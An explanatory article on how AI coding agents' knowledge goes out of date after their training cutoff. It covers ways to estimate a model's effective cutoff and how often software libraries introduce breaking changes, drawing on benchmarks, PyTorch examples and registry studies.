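# How AI agents go out of date after their training cutoff, and what to do about it

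## What a training cutoff is and why it matters more for agents

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a huge collection of text. They have to stop collecting at some point, and the model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The weights don't change when people use the model, so in its second year of use it still answers from the same material as on its first day, unless someone supplies newer information in the prompt or through a search tool.

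Developers could keep training a released model on new text, but they seldom do. The benchmark paper *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is often impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned earlier. Newer knowledge therefore mostly comes with a new model.

A model is already somewhat out of date at release, because training and evaluation take time after the data freeze. A developer of Google's Gemini software, in a talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, put the delay at six to twelve months. It can be shorter, as with Claude Fable 5.1, which has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Anthropic will not retire that model before September 2027, when its knowledge will be at least fourteen months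 old. A later model does not always have later knowledge, since Anthropic also gives June 2026 as the cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. These are declared cutoffs, and tests sometimes show a different effective cutoff.

*Temporal drift* is the growing mismatch between a fixed model and a changing world, and it affects more than software. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, whose knowledge seems to end in October 2023, about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The model relied on older, laxer American limits and expressed no doubt, although the EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. Software is the easiest place to study the problem because maintainers date and document their changes, and anyone can run code to see whether it still works.

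### Coding agents and the packages they use

A *coding agent* is a language model run in a loop to edit files, run commands and test the results until a task is done. The model only produces text. The *harness*, the software around it, finds the requests for action in that text, carries them out and adds the results to the next prompt.

Most code an agent writes depends on other people's code. A *dependency* is a third-party package that a project uses. The project lists its dependencies in a *manifest* file (in Python, often `requirements.txt`), and an installer downloads them from a *registry*, a public collection of packages such as Python's PyPI. A program uses each package through its *API*, the named functions and parameters the package offers.

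Packages carry version numbers, and many follow a convention called semantic versioning. In version 2.4.1, the 2 is the major number, the 4 the minor and the 1 the patch. Only a new major number should bring a *breaking change*, which makes working code fail or behave differently. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' knowledge of library versions, cautions that maintainers do not always follow this rule. Maintainers usually announce a *deprecation* before removing part of an API, which means that it still works but people should stop using it because it may be removed.

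A project's manifest can pin a dependency to one exact version, and teams often leave a pin unchanged for years because upgrading takes work. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 Python manifests on GitHub and found that a large share of the pinned versions were well behind the latest release. So the correct call is the one that exists in the project's installed version, which may be neither the newest version nor the one most common in the model's training data.

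### One PyTorch function under three names

PyTorch, a widely used Python library for deep learning, has a function for least-squares problems. Given matrices A and B, it finds the X that brings AX as close as possible to B. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces its history. The maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in version 1.2 (August 2019), then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in version 1.9 (June 2021).

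According to its release notes, PyTorch later removed `torch.gels` in version 1.3 and `torch.lstsq` in version 1.13 (October 2022). Both were minor releases, and strict semantic versioning doesn't allow such removals in minor releases.

According to the deprecation notice in PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* documentation, the function's replacement takes its arguments in the opposite order and returns different additional values. The old call `torch.lstsq(B, A)` is now `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. Wang and colleagues mistakenly present this 2021 change as a move to a new location with the same parameters.

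Suppose models trained at different times each have to write this call today. A model whose data ends in early 2019 can only have learned `torch.gels`, which fails on every version from 1.3 onwards. A model whose data ends in 2020 would most likely write `torch.lstsq(B, A)`. PyTorch's code change *Deprecate torch.lstsq* left that function working and added a warning that appears once, but from version 1.13 the same line stops the program.

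A model trained in 2026 has probably seen all three names, but it may not settle on the newest, because old code stays online. For 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs in eight Python libraries, Wang and colleagues collected 9,022 public functions that used the old API and 19,103 that used the new one. If training data is similar, a recent model has seen many examples of calls it should no longer write. Which call it writes depends heavily on the surrounding code. In the six open models whose probabilities Wang and colleagues could inspect, the deprecated call was more likely when the preceding lines came from a function that had used it, and the replacement was more likely otherwise. Those models are small and old by now, but language models in general continue a text the way similar texts continued.

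PyTorch also warns in the current function's documentation that the default value of one parameter may change in a future release.

### Missing, outdated and mixed knowledge

The PyTorch case contains three different errors, which call for different remedies.

*Missing knowledge* is information about things that appeared after the cutoff. The 2020 model cannot suggest `torch.linalg.lstsq` because nothing in its training data mentioned it. AI companies have this problem with their own products. Schmid and McDonald (2026) write in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that Google DeepMind's models are trained without any information about themselves, and may also lack information about recent changes to the software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to call them.

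A model has *outdated knowledge* when it learned the right answer and the answer later changed. The 2020 model that writes `torch.lstsq` is an example. According to the talk that Conffab summarises, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash kept writing code for a version of Google's SDK that Google had replaced, and filled in names of models that no longer existed. Supplying the new facts does not always fix this. *When LLMs Lag Behind*, a 2026 study of evolving APIs, gave models the specification of an updated API. In some of the failures, the model used only the old API, and in others it mixed old and new calls.

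*Mixed versions* can cause errors even when everything relevant came before the cutoff. Training compresses code written for many releases of a library into one set of weights, and Cipollone and colleagues point out that it includes no explicit mechanism for keeping the releases apart. The model can then make an *anachronistic error*, using an API or parameter that exists in some version of the library but not in the one the project uses. The API may be too old for that version or too new. In the forum thread *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a user called `torch.lstsq` and got an error saying that `torch` had no such attribute, probably because the installation was older than version 1.2. A model trained this year can make the same mistake in any project that pins an old version.

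A reader can't always tell from finished code why a model used an outdated function such as `torch.lstsq`. The model may never have seen the replacement, or it may have seen it thousands of times and followed the surrounding code instead. A model with a later cutoff would help in the first case but might not in the second, and it could do worse on a project that uses an old version of the library.

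### Two problems that resemble temporal drift

An agent can get worse because the provider changed the model, as operators often suspect, or because the project changed while the model stayed the same, which is temporal drift. Providers distinguish a snapshot, whose weights stay fixed, from an alias, a name that may later refer to a newer snapshot (both terms appear in Anthropic's *Models overview*). The usual defence against model changes is to use a fixed snapshot. This keeps the agent's behaviour steady but doesn't prevent temporal drift, because the model's knowledge still ages.

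An agent's saved notes can also go out of date. Many agents keep files about a user or a project and read them back in later sessions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, describes an agent that quoted an architectural decision from its project log although a newer entry had reversed it. Because the stale fact was in a file, the fix required no retraining, only an instruction to check the newest entry first. Files that people install to bring a model up to date can age in the same way, and Schmid and McDonald concede that they have no good way to update theirs beyond asking users to do it by hand.

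### Why acting raises the stakes

When a chatbot suggests an outdated function, a person reads the suggestion before using it and may notice the problem. A coding agent installs the package, writes the code, runs the program and commits the result itself. The person in charge may then see only a summary, or a change of several hundred lines.

One advantage of acting is that the agent finds out when something breaks. A *visible failure* produces an error. For example, PyTorch 2.6 still has a stub for `torch.lstsq` in *_linalg_utils.py* that only raises an error, and the message gives the correct replacement, including the argument order. An agent that runs its code will usually get past this in a step or two, though this takes extra time and computation.

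A *silent failure* is an outdated choice that produces no error, so nothing prompts a check. Imagine that a model has picked up the new PyTorch name but the old argument order, and writes `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`. If A and B are matrices with the same number of rows, the call runs. It solves the wrong problem. With the one-by-one matrices A = 2 and B = 6, the answer should be 3, and the reversed call returns one third. People make this mistake too. Kiran, in *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results*, passed the arguments to the old function in the new order and got 0.2, with no complaint from PyTorch, where another library gave 1.67. (A forum member replied that this particular matrix would probably have defeated the old function in either order.)

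Sometimes the same call starts returning a different result. Before PyTorch 1.13, `torch.floor_divide` returned −1 for −3 divided by 2; since then it has returned −2. In version 1.11, the maintainers changed which dimension of certain inputs `nn.Dropout2d` acts on. They restored the old behaviour in the next release, describing the change in the release notes as "a silent breaking change". *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from other software, including Python's built-in `sum()`, which became more accurate and so stopped matching totals already stored in a ledger.

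Ordinary tests give weak protection against this sort of change. Chen and colleagues took 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite and checked every repair that could be assembled from a prepared set of code fragments. Checks that used only typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single unusual input, written from the release note, reduced that to 6.5%. These figures don't measure how often agents write wrong repairs, but they suggest that passing a test suite written without consulting the release notes is poor evidence that an agent's knowledge is current.

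Web services can fail in the same way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes responses that have a success status but do not answer the request, for example because the service ignored a filter. If an agent uses a filter's former name, a service that skips parameters it does not recognise could return a list that looks complete but contains the wrong records.

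Small rates of silent failure add up over a long task. If each of n calls has an independent probability p of being silently wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is about 90% for ten calls and 37% for a hundred. A hundred calls is not many. Cipollone and colleagues note that a model inside an agent can write hundreds of API calls for one file in a single pass, and that it looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap, which a familiar call that still runs will not reveal. (They tested models without tools, so this part is an argument about agents and not a measurement.)

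The formula simplifies by assuming that errors are independent. A model that has learned the wrong argument order for a function will probably get it wrong throughout the project, so errors are likely to cluster, with more tasks without errors than the formula predicts and more errors in the rest. Once an agent commits an outdated call, that call also becomes part of the code that it and later agents use as a guide.

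## Finding out how old a model's knowledge is

A model's *knowledge age* is the time between its effective cutoff and the day someone uses it. To estimate it, an operator looks up the declared cutoff in the developer's documentation, ignores any date the model gives, and then tests the model on facts from the months around the declared date. Looking up the date takes minutes and may be enough for a rough plan, but testing is worth the extra work because the declared and effective cutoffs of some 2025 models differed by a year or more.

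### What developers publish

OpenAI gives one date for each model, such as 30 April 2026 on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. Google states a cutoff in the model's card, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Anthropic publishes a training data cutoff and a reliable knowledge cutoff, which is the end of the period that the model knows thoroughly and dependably. Both are June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, but the two dates can be months apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a search-marketing blog's compilation, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the training data. An operator should plan with the earlier date.

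Some Chinese developers put the cutoff date in less obvious places. According to the same compilation, MiniMax states the cutoff of its M3 model in the chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model. Alibaba gives only a year, 2026, in a system prompt for its recent Qwen models.

Second-hand dates need checking. According to the compilation, several articles put the cutoff of Gemini 3.5 Flash at January 2026, while Google's documentation gave January 2025. A developer's own pages can also disagree. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, five months before the date in the compilation.

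An agent may also use more than one model, such as a cheap one for searching files and an expensive one for writing code. In September 2026, the models Anthropic compared side by side had cutoffs ranging from February 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to June 2026 (Fable 5.1), so the cutoffs of such an agent's models could have been up to 16 months apart. Anthropic now lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in its main lineup.

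### Why the model's own answer is unreliable

For LLMLagBench, the benchmark described in the previous section, Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff. Of the 23 models for which they list a developer's date, six gave the same date and seventeen gave one that was too early, sometimes by years. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, answered September 2021, but OpenAI had declared July 2024.

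This is probably because most text about a model appears after its training data ends, while the data contains plenty of text about older models and their cutoffs. The compilation quotes a similar explanation from Qwen's maintainers, who warn that they don't train their models to identify themselves. Even a correct answer is little proof that a model learned its cutoff in training, since the date may be in the system prompt.

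Users can draw the wrong conclusion from these answers. In the forum post *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a customer who got a cutoff of June 2024 from GPT-5.5 suspected OpenAI of secretly substituting an older model. OpenAI's declared cutoff for GPT-5.5 is 1 December 2025. A substitution is possible, but models give wrong cutoffs so often that this answer is hardly evidence of one.

### Why the declared cutoff can mislead

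A model's declared cutoff is the date its training data ends, but coverage usually thins out before then because people keep writing about an event or a software release for years. Training data that ends in June includes the first announcements of a May release but almost none of the tutorials, forum answers and projects that will follow.

Old copies are another cause. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this with a measure called perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

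perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Text that closely resembles the training data gets a lower value.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. Their estimate of the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average, when the pages best match what the model learned. This differs slightly from the definition used here, which is the date after which a question test shows a drop in knowledge.

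For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, the lowest point fell in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia versions from 2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced this to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers draw on. Its newer releases contain a lot of old material, including old Wikipedia text on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters can keep two versions of a page that differ by some edits. A model called FalconRW matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020, although the makers of its training data had excluded wikipedia.org.

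Code may well have a worse version of the same problem, because copied repositories and old tutorials still use a library's API as it was when they were written.

Developers may also add newer material in a later stage of training. The model's knowledge then includes some recent information but lacks the broad coverage its declared date suggests, and it can drop off at more than one date.

The perplexity method requires the probabilities a model assigns to text the tester supplies, which in practice limits it to models with downloadable weights. For those models, it is fairly well suited to dating their knowledge of software, because a library's documentation, like a Wikipedia page, exists in many dated versions.

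### Testing with dated news questions

LLMLagBench needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models too. Pęzik and colleagues began with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them into stories. A language model extracted about 8,400 candidate questions, and people reviewed them all and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as when the actor Adan Canto died, which ruled out questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

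Each model received every question with instructions to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. A second language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). The grading model also marked refusals and evasive answers in a separate pass, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, and such a model would score zero even on events that its training data covered.

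The last step is to find the date at which the scores drop. Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in order of event date and applied an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It divides the series into segments so as to minimise

(sum of the segments' costs) + β × (number of breaks).

PELT commonly measures a segment's error as the sum of squared distances between its scores and their mean. The penalty β keeps the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. Take the ten scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. As a single segment, they have a mean of 1 and an error of 8. Splitting them in the middle gives two halves with means of 1.8 and 0.2 and a combined error of 1.6. The break reduces the error by 6.4, so PELT adds it if β is less than 6.4. The user doesn't have to specify the number of breaks in advance.

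The results for three models from 2025 differ a lot.

| Model | Model's own answer | Declared cutoff | Drops found by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

xAI's Grok-4 is the simple case, because its declared cutoff was right. It averaged 1.67 points up to November 2024, and its refusal rate then rose from 6.5% to 77%.

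Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer text. Their full results give some reason to doubt this, because at least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have a break in the same two weeks of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped a training stage at that moment. The questions may have become harder from then on, or a public source that all the companies use may contain less material from after that point. Either way, December 2024 is the safer estimate of when Sonnet 4's knowledge ends.

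GPT-OSS-120B shows why the test is worth running. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff. It refused only 32% of questions about later events, while Sonnet 4 refused 95%, so a user would have had little warning that the model had reached the end of its knowledge.

The method works less well on small models. Google declared an August 2024 cutoff for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the test found their last drops in May 2024 and January 2024, respectively. The smaller model averaged only 0.36 even in its higher-scoring period. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored so low throughout that PELT found no break. Lucky guesses (a question about a tennis match has two possible answers) and a lenient grader also add some noise.

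Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, and none of these figures applies to a current model. But they show that a declared cutoff can be accurate for one model and ten months too late for another, and that readers can't tell which is which from the documentation.

### A version of the test for software libraries

News questions are an unreliable test of what a model knows about code, because model developers collect news and code from different places and possibly at different times. A model that knows who won an election in November may not know about a library released two months earlier, particularly a small one. Cheng and colleagues make the same point when they define the effective cutoff separately for each source. An operator who cares about twelve libraries would do better to test the model on those twelve, using dated facts from their release notes.

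No published benchmark is needed for this. A workable version could run as follows.

1. From the release notes of each library, collect changes for every month from about two years before the declared cutoff up to today. Renamed functions, new parameters and changed defaults are all suitable. The date to record is the day the change first became public, which may be the day of a preview release.
2. Drop anything a model could guess. The changed rounding of PyTorch's `torch.floor_divide`, for example, makes a poor question because the function's name suggests the answer. The argument order of `torch.linalg.lstsq` is better, since a model that knows only the older function will probably get it wrong.
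3. Turn each change into a short coding task that names the library version, and run the code against that version. Where a change can't be tested by running code, ask a question with a fixed answer.
4. Switch off web search and documentation tools and call a fixed snapshot through the API. A chat application may add a system prompt or look things up, and the test would then measure that as well.
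5. Record refusals separately from wrong answers, and plot both by quarter for each library.

Two kinds of control task make the plot easier to interpret. Tasks on parts of the library that have not changed for years show whether the model learned the library at all. The model cannot have learned about changes made after its release, so its success rate on tasks about those changes shows how often it succeeds by guessing.

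Detecting a steep drop does not take many tasks. With 20 tasks per quarter and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a fall to 10% will stand out clearly but a fall to 55% will not. For libraries with few releases, it may only be possible to compare half-years. Success rates can also decline across versions released well before the cutoff, for reasons the cutoff does not explain, so a gradual decline is weaker evidence of the cutoff than a sudden drop. The tasks should stay private, since a later model might learn the answers if the test were published.

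### Current models and their retirement dates

How old a model's knowledge can get also depends on how long the provider keeps it running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date each active model could be retired, which for recent models is a year after release, and promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI announces a date only once it has decided to retire a model. It then normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including its Codex coding models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. A script can read the date from the `shutdown_date` field in OpenAI's API.

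The table lists such dates beside declared cutoffs. Some of its data comes from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, Google's list of API changes, *Gemma 4 12B* on the aggregator LLM Stats, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support. The table includes the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because their providers are phasing them out.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Released | End of service | Sources |
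|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | not before 9 November 2027 | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | not before 24 July 2027 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | none announced by OpenAI | OpenAI, endoflife.date |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, OpenAI |
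| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | deprecated 8 October 2026 | *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, Google |
| Gemma 4 12B (open-weight) | January 2025 | 23 May 2026 | none; users can keep the weights | LLM Stats |

Models newer than some of these are already available, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who uses one should look up its cutoff, which may be no later than an older model's. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, came out fourteen months after Gemini 2.5 Flash but has the same declared cutoff.

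To find how old a model's knowledge will be at retirement, add its time in service to the age of its knowledge at release. GPT-5's knowledge was 10 months old at release and will be 26 months old when OpenAI shuts the model down on 11 December, after 16 months of service. Counting from the end of June 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge is 4 months old at release and at least 16 months old at retirement. It may be older, because Anthropic often keeps a model in service beyond the minimum period. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, stayed in service for 14 months.

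These ages are based on declared cutoffs, so they are too low for any model whose effective cutoff is earlier. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge is now about 29 months old by OpenAI's date but about 39 months old by the news test. endoflife.date still lists the model as active, and people could keep running their own copies even if OpenAI stopped offering it. Retirement eventually forces users of a hosted model to upgrade, but operators of an open-weight model have to decide for themselves when to replace it.

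The end date also depends on where an operator gets the model. GitHub (2026) set 1 September 2026 as the date for removing Claude Opus 4.5 from its coding assistant Copilot, while Anthropic's API will offer the model until 22 January 2027. Amazon's cloud service promises to keep GPT-6 Astra available until at least 8 September 2027 (AWS, *GPT-6 Astra*), although OpenAI has named no end date.

Requests to a retired model normally fail, which the operator will notice. But since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for the retired Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an agent's model can change while its configuration stays the same. An operator who has recorded a knowledge age under the old name needs to look up the new model's cutoff and run the test again.

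## Measuring how fast software changes

To judge how much a model has missed, an operator needs to know both its knowledge age and how fast the software around it changes. Fourteen months can bring dozens of breaking changes in one library and none in another. People use at least four different rates to describe how fast software changes, often without saying which one they mean.

| Rate | Unit | How to count it |
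|---|---|---|
| New releases | releases per package per year | version numbers and dates in the registry |
| Releases with breaking changes | breaking releases per package per year | release notes, or a tool that compares each version with the one before |
| Changes to a particular API | changes per API per year | the API's parameters and behaviour in successive installed versions |
| Changes that break a project's code | breaking upgrades per project per year | building and testing the project after each upgrade |

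These rates can differ widely. In the 3.2 years from version 1.2 (August 2019) to version 1.13 (October 2022), PyTorch's maintainers published eleven minor releases, or 3.4 a year. At least three of them (1.3, 1.11 and 1.13) included one of the breaking changes described earlier, or at least 0.9 breaking releases a year. The least-squares function lost an old name twice, or about 0.6 times a year. A project that stayed on one version throughout had no breaks.

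### Counting from registries, release notes and installed versions

Registries list the versions of a package with their publication dates, so a short script can count releases. The count should leave out previews and releases that the maintainers withdrew, and it should handle fixes for older versions carefully. *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026), a dataset covering Rust's package registry, compares each release with the highest version published before it and skips fixes to older versions. If maintainers publish 1.0.0, 1.1.0, 1.0.5 and 1.2.0 in that order, this method skips 1.0.5 and compares 1.1.0 with 1.0.0 and 1.2.0 with 1.1.0.

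*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) found that users of outdated versions of popular Java libraries were a median of 370 days and seven versions behind. That suggests about seven releases a year within one major version. This estimate is rough because it divides one median by another, and it is probably too high for the average library because it leaves out libraries that published nothing new.

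Release notes are the easiest place to find breaking changes, but checking only the deprecations section isn't enough. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, went through the changelogs of 33 libraries. Only 38 of the 165 releases in their trial sample had a deprecations section. A search for 15 word stems, including "deprecat", "mov" and "instead", matched more than 99% of the relevant entries in the sample.

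Maintainers can only write down the breaking changes they know about, so comparing the versions directly is also worthwhile. Tools such as japicmp for Java and cargo-semver-checks for Rust compare the public APIs of two versions and report removed functions and changed types. They can't detect that a function with the same name and parameters now returns a different value, so a count based on them is a minimum. Such changes in behaviour made up 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes (68%) in an analysis of npm, the JavaScript registry, cited in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies.

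For a Python package, an operator can install the two versions in separate environments, list every public function with its parameters and default values, and compare the lists. Default values are worth including because a new default can change results without raising an error. In one example from Chen and colleagues' review, such a change in scikit-learn's `SVC` classifier moved a model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82.

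The last step is to run the calls that matter to the project, because a list of names doesn't show whether they still work. Such a list would include `torch.lstsq` in PyTorch 2.6, although only the stub remains. He and Xiao found the opposite case more often. Of 753 deprecated APIs that had lost their original definition or stopped working, about a quarter went through these two changes in different releases. Most of those lost the definition first, while an alias or similar device kept the old call working.

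### Breaking changes in minor and patch releases

If every maintainer followed semantic versioning, no minor or patch release would break anything. The largest check of this, *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021), examined 119,879 upgrades from one library version to the next on Maven Central, the main Java registry, from 2005 to 2018. The study counted an upgrade as breaking if it included any of 31 kinds of change that can stop already compiled code from working with the new version, leaving out parts of a library that its maintainers had labelled as unstable.

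By this measure, 61.8% of major releases, 37.9% of minor releases and 14.6% of patch releases were breaking. Patch releases are so common that they still accounted for 42% of all breaking releases in this sample. Major releases accounted for 6%, so someone who watches only for new major versions would miss most breaking releases. Breaking patch releases were smaller, though, with a median of 5 breaking changes, compared with 28 for breaking major releases.

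Maintainers have become more careful over time. The share of minor and patch releases that broke something fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. An earlier study of the same registry found that major and minor releases were equally likely to break something, at about 36% each. Ochoa and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier study's less accurate comparison tool and its inclusion of many packages that nobody uses as libraries.

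The newest figures are for Rust. Hassnain drew 450 releases at random, each from a different package, and could check 305 of them with cargo-semver-checks. After reading the code behind every warning, Hassnain confirmed breaking changes in at least 14.9% of minor releases (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 23.1%) and 8.7% of patch releases (4.7% to 15.8%). The intervals are wide because the sample is small. An earlier study of the 1,000 most-downloaded Rust packages found a rate of only 3.2%. Maintainers of popular packages may be more careful than most, but the two studies also used different methods.

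For Go, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) gives a combined figure for minor and patch upgrades.

| Registry | Sample | Minor | Patch | Both together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 98,591 upgrades, 2005–2018 | 37.9% | 14.6% | 20.1% | Ochoa and colleagues |
| Maven Central | upgrades in 2018 only | 30.1% | 9.6% | 16.0% | Ochoa and colleagues |
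| crates.io (Rust) | 204 releases up to September 2026 | 14.9% | 8.7% | 11.8% | Hassnain |
| Go modules | upgrades among about 124,000 libraries | – | – | 28.6% | *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* |

Multiplying these shares of releases by the number of releases a year gives yearly rates. A Java library with seven releases a year, 16% of them breaking, would have about 1.1 breaking releases a year outside its major versions. The seven and the 16% come from different samples and years, so operators should replace them with counts for the libraries they use.

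Packages below version 1.0 need separate treatment because semantic versioning doesn't guarantee compatibility between their releases. Rust's package manager treats a step from 0.4 to 0.5 as a breaking change, and npm's default version ranges do the same. In CratesBump, 82% of the release pairs are below 1.0. Rust's rule classifies 35.4% of all pairs as major changes, compared with 2.8% when only the first version number is considered.

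PyPI seems to have no registry-wide count of this kind. The Python studies follow selected libraries and usually count changes to individual APIs. The available npm studies mostly measure breakage in the packages that use a library.

### How often a particular API changes

Even a release with many breaking changes may leave most of a library alone. For their benchmark LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues tracked 11,386 public APIs in PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions. They counted an API as present in a version only if the official documentation listed it and they could also find it in the installed package. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the APIs were evolving, meaning that the maintainers added them, removed them or changed their parameters during the period covered. PyTorch had the highest share. (Models did worse on these APIs than on stable ones, as the next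 section describes.)

The figure includes new APIs, which usually don't break existing code. The parameters changed at least once for 23% of PyTorch's APIs, 16% of NumPy's and 22% of SciPy's; other evolving APIs were added or removed during the period. A model with an early cutoff won't know about the added APIs, and its knowledge of APIs that were removed or given new parameters will be out of date. Removals and new parameters matter more to an operator who mainly worries about the model writing calls that fail.

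It would be wrong to read the 33% to 71% as a yearly rate. Cipollone and colleagues chose the versions that GitHub projects pin most often, not a fixed number of years. Anyone who knows the release dates of the first and last versions compared can do the conversion. If a share f of the APIs in the first version changed or disappeared over T years, the average yearly share is

1 − (1 − f)^(1/T).

For a made-up library in which 40% of the APIs changed over four years, this gives 12% a year. Dividing 40% by four would give 10%, which is too low because each year's changes apply to a shrinking group of APIs that have not changed yet. f should exclude APIs added after the first version. The formula also assumes a steady pace of change, which is rare in libraries because a major version may change more APIs in a day than changed in the previous three years.

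An average for Python would hide large differences between libraries. He and Xiao found 830 cases up to March 2025 in which a changelog named both a deprecated API and its replacement. Of these, 124 were in pandas, 109 in matplotlib, 52 in PyTorch and one in the HTTP library requests. These are totals over each library's recorded history, and some libraries are much older or larger than others. Still, an operator whose agent mostly writes pandas code has more changes to keep up with than one whose agent mostly calls requests.

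Deprecation doesn't always give users time to react. *pymatgen*, a library for materials science, now typically announces removals 6 to 12 months ahead, according to *pymatgen* (2026), a paper on its development. But the old call still ran after the deprecation notice for only 68.6% of He and Xiao's 830 APIs. For the rest, it seems to have stopped working in or before the release that carried the notice, so a model trained before that release would have had no warning.

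### How often a change breaks an actual project

Most breaking changes affect code that a given project never calls. Ochoa and colleagues analysed a random sample of 15,701 cases in which a Java project used a library that had a newer release, and found that the newer release would have broken the project's code in 7.9% of them. In separate samples for each type of release, the share was 5.0% for patch releases, 7.8% for minor releases, 11.7% for major releases and 16.8% for releases numbered below 1.0.

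Waiting makes each upgrade riskier. Chen and colleagues' review cites another Maven study in which 4.35% of updates to the next version broke the project, compared with 11.58% of updates to the latest version. The figure was 20.6% for projects that used a library's internal functions, which its maintainers don't promise to keep stable.

A project that upgrades each of its 20 direct dependencies to the latest version once a year could therefore expect about 20 × 0.1158, or 2.3, breaking upgrades a year. This is only an illustration, since the updates in that study did not each cover one year. For a better estimate, maintainers could use the project's own history, upgrading one dependency at a time in a copy of the project, building it, running the tests and recording the failures. The count will miss upgrades that change results without failing a test.

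npm studies give a similar impression but use a different unit. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) examined 384 packages that depend on others and found that breaking changes had affected 11.7% of them. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) reports further results from what appears to be the same sample. The breaks affected 13.9% of the packages' releases, and 44% of the breaking changes came from minor or patch versions. These are shares of packages and releases over their history, so nobody should set them beside the Maven figures, which are per upgrade.

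A project can also break because of a change in a package its developers never chose. According to Chen and colleagues' review, 57.8% of the breaking changes that reached npm projects came through indirect dependencies, the dependencies of a project's own dependencies. Counting only the packages listed in a project's manifest would miss these changes.

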